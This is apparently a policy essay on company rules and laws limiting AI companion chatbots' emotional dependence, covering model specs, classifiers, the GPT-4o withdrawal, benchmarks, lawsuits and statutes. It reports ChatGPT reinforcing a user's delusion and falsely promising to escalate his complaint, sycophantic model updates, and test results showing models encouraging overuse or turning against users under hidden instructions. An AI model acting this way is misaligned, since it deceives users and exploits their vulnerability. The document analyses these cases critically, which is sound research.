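The same document says Claude can explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, because the user can always ask separately whether tarot works. It also says that if someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but can point out that things look clearer in hindsight. By the same reasoning, Claude could tell the man what his religion teaches about the dead, but not that his father forgives him.

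*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on paternalism from OpenAI's revised rules, which says that a model undermines someone's agency when it "privately decides" what they really want. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, and help him think about it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what he will eventually decide as his decision. Sharma and colleagues found similar cases, in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted them at once.

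Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI cut "love humanity" and kindness from the document as matters of style. Care is still one of the five values, so I doubt the change will matter much to a grieving user. The new guidance on memory may matter more. By his account, the model should use what it remembers silently or naturally where it can. That is tactful, but it makes it harder for the widow to see when her disclosures are shaping the replies.

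### How companies enforce them, and how that fails

Developers enforce their limits mainly through training. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that replies that missed its standard fell by 65% to 80%. Search Engine Journal reports that one target was emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company also added emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. On OpenAI's hardest test conversations about emotional reliance, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and used a model to grade the replies.

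OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long conversation. Anthropic's own tests on suicide and self-harm, published that December, show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations and 70% of real conversations that it took over partway through.

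Training may also fail to carry over to new settings. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team wrote, in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could learn to mention friends and family when a user says she is lonely, then fail to do so when a conversation about a bank form drifts into grief. The remark is general and doesn't measure how often this happens with emotional support. But it comes from a company that relies heavily on shaping character, and it gives us a reason not to assume that a model will behave well just because its developer has written a good rule.

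Classifiers are separate programs that read a conversation and flag signs of distress, delusion or dependence. They are useful only if the flags lead to action. In 2025 a Canadian man, Allan Brooks, spent nearly a month believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks when Adler ran them on the conversation. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely said it would escalate the matter inside OpenAI.

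Classifiers can also flag users who aren't emotionally attached. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment, or 1,500 in every million. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 attached users and 9,985 other people, so 88% of its flags would be wrong. With so many false alarms, a company could reasonably ask flagged users a gentle question, but could not reasonably lock them out.

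ChatGPT has shown **break reminders** during long sessions since August 2025, and Character.AI notifies people after an hour. People can dismiss these reminders with a tap. The reminders are also based on time spent rather than dependence, so someone who can't sleep without a ten-minute chat every night will never see one.

**Routing** sends a sensitive message to a different model, usually one that reasons for longer before it replies. OpenAI introduced this in September 2025. Some users complained that ChatGPT's manner changed partway through a conversation, and that they could find out which model had replied only by asking. Someone who has just confided something painful may feel rejected by the sudden change of tone.

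**Age limits** depend on knowing how old users are. Children can enter a false birth date, so OpenAI now also estimates age from how an account is used and applies its teenage settings when in doubt. Some adults will therefore get the teenage settings until they prove their age, which can require a selfie or an identity document.

The bluntest tool is to **remove** a feature or a whole model, and it can hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

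### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the same day removed GPT-4o, until then the default model, from ChatGPT's menu. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm and flattering manner, and one user told OpenAI in a Reddit question-and-answer session that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to be cooler, and reported that it had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts meant to provoke them.

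Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Sam Altman called the sudden withdrawal a mistake. The company also made GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, and users protested again. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day by then, though given ChatGPT's size, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

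OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o because it wanted a simpler menu and had a better model, and it didn't present the change as a limit on attachment. But the change did replace a more sycophantic system with a less sycophantic one, which is what many critics of AI companions ask for, and people grieved. Their distress doesn't prove that keeping GPT-4o would have been good for them, since people also suffer when they give up something harmful. Still, a company should count this distress as a harm caused by the limit, and one that grows the longer it waits to impose it.

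The way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o probably made the protest worse. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that some people relied on GPT-4o for their work and others had a relationship with it. She concluded that giving users no choice turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights.

### Character.AI and the under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it capped their use at two hours a day, and planned to lower the cap as the date approached. It offered them interactive stories instead, and began checking ages with its own software and an outside company's. The changes followed a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself.

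The two-hour cap was generous, since Smalley reported that users typically spend about that long on the platform each day. The ban on open-ended chat restricted them more. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes young users flooding forums with posts about their grief at losing "the only 'person' who listens". The article, co-written by the psychiatrist Allen Frances, still calls the company's steps bold and expresses hope that others will follow.

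A ban is easier to defend for a 14-year-old than for an adult, who can consent. But nobody has published a study of what happened to these teenagers afterwards. Some may have turned to friends, and others may have entered a false age or moved to an app with fewer rules. A few may have lost the only place where they talked about wanting to die. Reducing access gradually over four weeks was kinder than cutting it off overnight, but it left little time to find another confidant.

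### What outside tests have found

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a benchmark of how models respond to people who treat them as companions. They wrote its 368 messages based on psychological theory and users' own posts, then sorted models' replies into those that reinforce companionship (such as by flattering the user or claiming human feelings), those that maintain boundaries (such as by pointing to other people or to the model's limits) and those that do neither. Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude 4 all reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. This fits the rise in relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues measured across 100 models.

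A warm reply to one message doesn't necessarily break a company's rules, though. Anthropic wants Claude to give emotional support, and a model that recited its limits after every friendly remark would be tiresome and sometimes cruel. So *INTIMA* is better evidence of how models tend to respond than of whether they follow their developers' rules.

*HumaneBench*, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, tested 15 models on 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals. Each model answered under its ordinary settings, then with instructions to put the user's wellbeing first, and then with instructions to disregard it. Every model did better when instructed to put wellbeing first. About two thirds became actively harmful when instructed to disregard it, while GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued to protect it. Even under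 ordinary settings, nearly all the models encouraged users who showed signs of overuse to keep talking.

Three AI models did the scoring, which is a weakness. But the result on instructions matters because any company that builds an app on someone else's model can give it instructions that users rarely see. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid these companies to turn a model against its users. A sentence or two of instructions turned most of the other models in the test against their users.

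Both benchmarks used models from 2025, so their scores don't apply to current ones, and there is less independent evidence on products released in 2026. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers at length and found that it failed in five key areas. That is a poor result for a product with some of the company's strictest rules, but it doesn't show how the adult version behaves.

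Another limitation of these tests is that most look at one reply or a short exchange, whereas both companies' rules on reliance concern what happens to a person over months. A model could pass every test of single replies and still, over many nights of conversation, lead the widow to see her sister as hard work.

### Setting limits by situation

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, think that developers have been choosing between two bad options. One is to apply restrictions to everyone, for example by removing sympathetic language, which takes support away from people it helps and may drive them to systems with no rules. The other is to apply them only to groups such as minors and the elderly, but no list of vulnerable groups is complete, and people's vulnerability changes over time, for example after a divorce.

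They would rather have the system respond to a user's situation. They describe five kinds: physical (her safety or health is at risk), emotional (she is struggling to regulate her feelings), cognitive (the conversation may distort her beliefs), autonomy (someone or something else may be making her decisions) and relational (her mood has come to depend on the system). Several can occur at once, and the most urgent takes priority. Belonging to a group raises the starting level of protection but doesn't determine the response.

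One of their examples is a 78-year-old with heart failure who lives alone and is grieving for a spouse. They use the case to show how lists of rules fail, since rules for the old, the ill and the isolated may conflict. The case can also test their own proposal. Suppose she writes late one evening that she misses her husband, that her ankles have swollen, and that she has to sleep in a chair because she can't breathe lying down. She asks whether to double her water tablet, and adds that she won't wake her daughter because only the chatbot understands her.

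| What she writes | Situation | What the framework requires | A reply that would meet it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She can't breathe lying down | Physical | State the urgency plainly and give emergency routes | Her heart failure may be getting worse. She should ring a doctor now, or an ambulance if she is breathless sitting up |
| Should she double the tablet? | Cognitive | Put accuracy before agreement, and invite her to check | It can't tell whether that is safe for her, and the doctor can |
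| She misses her husband | Emotional | Acknowledge the feeling without amplifying it | A sentence on how hard the nights must be |
| Only the chatbot understands her | Relational | Make no claim to a unique bond, and point towards other people | Her daughter would probably want to be woken for this |

When someone is upset, the system should normally acknowledge their feelings before giving advice. Here that could delay help, so the medical warning comes first. If she is breathing normally a week later and wants to talk about her husband, the emergency is over and the system shouldn't keep treating her as if she were in crisis, whereas a blanket rule would have given her a helpline number both times.

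The framework handles this case well, but two of its requirements are hard to meet together. Xu and colleagues want systems to spot attachment as it forms, which they say is visible only across many conversations. They also forbid any lasting classification of a user, because a stored label would stay with her. A system could perhaps avoid the label by keeping a record of what she wrote and judging it afresh each time, but that record would be long and intimate.

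They are also more willing than Anthropic to override what people say they want. They think a user who has lost their judgement may still be entirely satisfied, so a system should never treat agreement as authorisation. They do ask that interventions be gentle and that users be able to dispute them. Even so, a competent widow who has thought about her nightly conversations and likes them would find it hard to prove that the preference is her own.

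Nobody has tested the framework, and its authors acknowledge that it demands more than current systems reliably deliver. A system that checks every conversation for five kinds of problem will also often flag problems that aren't there, for the same statistical reason that classifiers do.

### Rules and revenue

A company that follows a rule against fostering dependence may give up revenue. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for "revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they improve our lives and not out of compulsion.

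A company can break such a commitment without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users wrote, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial seemed to like it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that put their autonomy at risk, so any developer that trains on user approval faces the same risk.

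The commercial pressure to keep users chatting depends on how a company charges. With a flat monthly fee, every extra message costs the company money, so it profits from users who keep subscribing but rarely write. With advertising, it earns more the longer users stay. Anthropic and OpenAI also charge for access to their models by the amount of text processed, so they earn more when a companion app built on one of those models keeps its users chatting longer. The app's maker decides how hard to push for this, and the developer's rules therefore restrict one of the developer's own customers.

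The GPT-4o episode shows how this can happen even when users pay a flat fee. The people most attached to the model were also among those most likely to pay for it, and OpenAI restored it only for subscribers. Those subscribers got what they had asked for, but a company can't tell from users' willingness to pay whether their attachment is good for them.

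## What limits has the law set?

A company can't drop a statute when it starts to cost money, as it can with its own rules. Since 2025, lawmakers in the United States, Europe and China have written or proposed many rules for companion chatbots. Much of the pressure for these rules came from parents whose children had died.

### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to create attachments like the one he had formed to one of them. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November. Four concerned deaths, three of them of adults. Allan Brooks, whose delusion ChatGPT had encouraged, brought one of the others.

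To win, a family has to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused the death. Causation is usually harder to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the dead person's own act, and a company can point to earlier illness or to replies in which the chatbot urged the person to get help. OpenAI says that ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to get help more than 100 times. His parents allege that it also encouraged his suicide. Both claims could be true, since the conversations went on for months.

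Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers what its characters write. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of Garcia's case go ahead. In January 2026, before any jury heard the case, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlements left open whether a company is liable for the bond its product creates.

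*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The suit relies on consumer protection law, which covers adults as well as minors and lets a state challenge how a company presents its product without proving that the product killed a particular person. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders.

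### Notices and crisis protocols

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists New York, California and Hawaii, where the laws are already in force, and Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, where they take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for spotting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help.

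California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and video-game characters that can talk only about the game. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users probably falls within the definition, whatever its maker calls it.

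The company's duties depend on the user's age:

- It must tell any user that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled.
- It must have a crisis protocol and publish the details. From July 2027 it must also report each year how often it referred people to crisis services.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual images.

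Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The notice does little for the widow, who has never thought her chatbot was a person. Weizenbaum's secretary didn't think his program was a person either when she asked him to leave the room. Typical users of Character.AI spend about two hours a day on the platform, so they may not stay long enough to see the three-hour reminder. The crisis protocol is more useful, but it applies only once someone expresses suicidal thoughts. The annual count of referrals won't show whether the referrals helped, and a high number could mean either that a company has many users in distress or that its detector is sensitive.

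Earlier drafts of SB 243 went further than the final law. One would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, the pattern that makes slot machines hard to stop playing, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Another, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined, would have required regular outside audits. An industry coalition opposed the bill, and the final text contains neither provision.

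Other states have different rules. Tobey and colleagues report that Washington requires companies to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, and that Oregon requires further help, based on clinical best practice, for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. New York's 2025 law requires reminders every three hours for adults as well as children. It carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

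### Claims to be a professional

Every state prohibits treating patients without a licence, and legislators have begun to apply the same idea to software. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws devoted to chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to. Utah, Nevada and Illinois passed the first three in 2025.

| State | What the law does |
| --- | --- |
| Utah | Allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. Companies can't sell users' health information or use what someone writes to target advertisements, except for the chatbot itself |
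| Nevada | Forbids companies to claim that an AI can provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois | Forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may still use it for administration and, with the client's consent, some other support |

Utah's law comes close to the ban on hidden promotion that Figueroa wants. But its exception would let a company notice that the widow is lonely on Sundays and offer her a subscription to the chatbot then.

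The Illinois ban is the strictest and the most disputed. Slingshot AI blocked its wellbeing app, Ash, in the state and told people who tried to download it that the law banned apps like Ash but not unregulated chatbots. The company was defending its own business, but its complaint has some merit. A general-purpose assistant that never calls itself a therapist can still comfort people in Illinois, and when Ash left the UK, about a quarter of the former users who answered a survey said they had no support at all. Supporters of the ban can reply that commercial therapy chatbots gave appropriate answers only about half the time in Moore and colleagues' test.

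Pennsylvania has used an older kind of law. It sued Character.AI for practising medicine unlawfully, a charge that states normally bring against people. The company's natural defence is that its characters are fiction, as disclaimers on its site state, and that they no more practise medicine than an actor playing a doctor on television. But users can ask a character about their own symptoms and get an answer, which television viewers can't do with an actor. A disclaimer also loses much of its force if the character claims that its licence is real. Character.AI's bankruptcy needn't end the case, because American bankruptcy law generally pauses private lawsuits but lets states continue to enforce their regulations.

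### Rules for the relationship itself

Two laws signed in 2026 regulate how chatbots interact with users under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September. The Legislature's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), names it "Adam's Law". On 28 October, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026).

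| | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming to have feelings | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Banned |
| Flattery | The same, but only for praise out of proportion to the context | Banned |
| Emotional support | The same, for encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for it | No unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions |
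| Memory of personal matters | Off unless a parent turns it on, with an exception for safety | No use after twelve hours or in a later session |
| Time | One hour at a stretch and two hours a day, unless a parent changes it | No limit |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Harmed children can sue | Up to $25,000 per violation, in cases that the attorney general brings |

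California's list also covers discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest and asking for gifts to keep the relationship going. The last item fits Replika, whose characters' moods depend partly on the gifts a user buys. Because of a flaw in SB 1119's timing, California seems set to require less for children in the first six months of 2027 than it does now. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, and new Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement duties start on 1 July.

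New York's rules apply if a chatbot produces a forbidden output "at any point", whereas California's law lets a company defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures. If a chatbot sent New York teenagers a million replies a day and flattered them in one of every 10,000, the company would commit 100 violations a day and face up to $2.5 million in daily penalties. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, so one in 10,000 would be an excellent record. An attorney general is unlikely to pursue every violation, but companies would have to guess which ones would be pursued.

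Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, said New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives two of the Forum's examples. A chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" may be offering encouragement or illegal flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a chocolate bar on Tuesday, the law might bar the chatbot from taking the allergy into account. California's law avoids this second problem by exempting information the chatbot needs to keep the child safe.

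The memory rule may also do little to prevent attachment. In the trials with adults, memory increased disclosure but barely affected attachment, which supports limiting memory to protect privacy more than to prevent attachment. The evidence for limiting simulated feelings is better, because warmth did increase attachment. But warm models also slightly improved people's mood, and a limit would also take that benefit away from a lonely 15-year-old whose mother has just died.

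**Age checks** also burden adults. In New York, a company must check a user's age before offering the restricted features, and it can't rely on the user's word that they are an adult. It must offer at least one method that doesn't need a government document or that keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information immediately afterwards. Some adults will refuse, because anonymity is one of the reasons people confide in chatbots. A widow who refuses gets the child's version, which can't bring up her husband the next day. California lets companies rely on age information from a phone's operating system or an app store, or apply the children's protections to everyone.

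Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told reporters that New York's wording also raises First Amendment concerns. Its members have money at stake, but courts will have to take the argument seriously. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, because children have speech rights too. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check ages, because states may keep such material from minors. A chatbot that tells a teenager it enjoyed their talk seems closer to a violent video game than to pornography. New York's best reply is that it is regulating the design of a product, as it might regulate a toy. No court has made a final ruling on that argument.

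The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, dated 17 September 2026, still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. It would stop children under 15 from opening social media accounts on their own, but Galissaire (2026) points out in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that it sets no similar age for chatbots. She cites a French survey in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it.

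*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that Article 14 would require companies whose chatbots are open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they also couldn't reuse what a child had told them before, except for safety. The article covers general-purpose assistants as well as AI companions. The UK plans a narrower measure, a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) objects that teenagers mostly use ChatGPT, and treat it as a confidant rather than a lover.

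### What is left for adults

Very little of this protects the widow herself.

| | An adult | A 15-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | A notice if she might mistake the chatbot for a person, and a crisis protocol | Also limits on time, memory, flattery, romance and claims to feel |
| New York | Regular notices and a crisis protocol | Also the ban on twelve unsafe features |
| European Union | A notice, and a ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | Also the KIDS Act, if it passes |
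| China | Rules on dependence that cover all ages | Also extra rules for minors |

The European ban on manipulation is in Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since February 2025. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Suppose the widow says goodnight and her companion pleads that it needs her. To punish the company, a regulator would have to establish four things:

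1. The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. A program that pretends to be lonely may qualify, although a company could say that nobody designed the line on purpose.
2. The technique materially distorted her behaviour by impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It is enough for this to be the effect, even if the company didn't intend it.
3. She made a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a plea like this kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye.
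4. This caused her significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The case fails at the fourth step, because 26 extra seconds of conversation isn't a significant harm. The Act's preamble counts harms that build up over time, so a regulator could rely on a year of such goodnights. But the regulator would then have to show that the companion, and not her bereavement, had left her isolated, which none of the year-long studies could do. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerability, but only if it comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The preamble's examples of such situations include extreme poverty and belonging to a minority, but not grief.

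The EU has no law specifically about AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) note in a briefing for the European Parliament, but its general laws sometimes apply. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's maker, to stop processing Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million for breaches of privacy law. Luka removed erotic conversation from Replika around the time of the order, and many adult users were distraught. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, wants the EU to regulate AI companions through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission is still preparing.

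China has gone furthest in protecting adults. Five government agencies published its rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Emotional dependence is one of the risks they address. The December 2025 draft required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when someone seemed addicted, remind people to take a break after two hours, and let them leave without obstruction. That last rule would cover chatbots that plead with users not to leave, without requiring proof of harm. But to assess dependence, a company has to monitor what users confide, and Chinese users have good reason to worry about who else might see it.

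Lawmakers elsewhere have mostly chosen to inform adults and let them decide, which avoids paternalism. But a notice that the chatbot is an AI leaves out what the widow would most need to know, such as whether its replies tend to keep people talking.

### Can anyone measure dependence before it does harm?

A rule against features "likely to create emotional dependencies" requires companies to predict a dependence that takes months to develop. A single reply can't show that someone finds the chatbot hard to give up or relies less on other people. Roeingh adds that a child can return to a companion and find comfort in it without obvious harm, so returning isn't enough to show dependence either.

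California's solution is to regulate things that are easier to check. A company can count hours, and an inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and count how often it protests, as De Freitas and colleagues did. These tests are cheap, and a company can run them before release. But they measure the chatbot's behavior rather than its effect on the user, who could still end up talking to no one else even if the chatbot never pleads.

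A regulator could instead require a company to run a trial that randomly assigns volunteers to its product or a plainer version and compares them after a month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth led about one additional person in every 23 to want the model more while liking it less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, a company would need about 1,500 people in each group. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a small app company probably couldn't, and both would have to repeat the trial whenever they replaced the underlying model.

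Economists can test more directly whether people can give something up. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid randomly chosen Americans to use social media less for a few weeks. These participants still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. Others were offered a tool for limiting their own use, and many used it, which is consistent with wanting to stop and finding it hard. The economists estimated in 2022 that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use. A similar experiment with an AI companion, which also recorded how often people saw their friends, would test both parts of the definition.

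Even a good trial could miss the worst cases. If a product made one user in 1,000 severely dependent, a trial of 1,500 people would have a 22% chance of including no such case. Probably few volunteers would have been widowed in the past month. The strictest rules protect children, but researchers can't ethically give children a chatbot to see whether they become dependent on it. They would have to rely on results from adults, although a design that has little effect on a 17-year-old may affect a 10-year-old quite differently.

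The alternative is to look for dependence after release. The KIDS Act would require all but the smallest companies to keep monitoring risks. Monitoring would catch problems that a trial missed, but only after they had affected some users. It also raises the same privacy problem as China's draft, unless companies survey a sample of users who agree to take part.

### Chatbots that speak for God

None of the American laws described here was written for spiritual guidance, but a few apply to it incidentally. States don't license clergy, so a chatbot that calls itself a priest isn't falsely claiming to hold a licence. Illinois exempts religious counselling from its ban on AI therapy, but the exemption is for clergy and other religious leaders. Whether an AI pastor that comforts a depressed man is giving him therapy remains an open question.

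New York's law has the clearest effect. From January, a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is a living person or character, or imply that it has "an authority figure role". On a plain reading, that rules out a chatbot that speaks to a 16-year-old as Jesus or as her priest. A tool that only searches church documents might be exempt, because the law doesn't cover research assistants that can't discuss anything else.

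China's draft rules barred content involving "illegal religious activities", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Because the Chinese state decides which religious activities are legal, this protects the government's control of religion more than it protects believers. European privacy law does more to protect believers. It treats information about a person's religious beliefs as especially sensitive, like health information, so a company usually needs the person's explicit consent to use it.

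The US Constitution limits how far a law could regulate spiritual advice. In 1944 the Supreme Court considered the leaders of the "I AM" movement, who had raised money by claiming to heal the sick through divine powers. It held that a jury could ask whether they sincerely believed this but not whether it was true. A state therefore can't punish a chatbot's maker for teaching false doctrine. The sincerity test is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no beliefs. But a prosecutor could still ask whether the company believed what it told customers, such as an advertisement that God really answered through its app.

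Courts have been just as reluctant to judge the quality of religious counselling. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the parents of a 24-year-old who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. SB 243 has no exception for religion, so California now requires religious companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, though it doesn't require this of pastors.

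That rule would probably survive a challenge because it applies to every companion chatbot and neither favors nor disfavors any belief. New York's is more vulnerable because, since 2021, the Supreme Court has been suspicious of laws that burden religion while exempting comparable secular activity. A church could object that New York exempts customer service chatbots but not ones used for Sunday school. The state would answer that a customer service bot that can discuss only parcels doesn't pose the same risk to a child.

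Rules about what a counsellor may advocate are harder still to defend. In March 2026 the court sided with a Christian counsellor who had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors as it applied to her conversations with clients. If software companies have similar rights, a state would struggle to stop a chatbot from encouraging religious conversion. It would also struggle to stop a chatbot from agreeing that a user is a prophet, because a court would have to decide that he isn't one. The state could more easily defend a rule requiring the chatbot to respond to signs that a user hasn't slept for days or intends to hurt someone, regardless of his religious beliefs.
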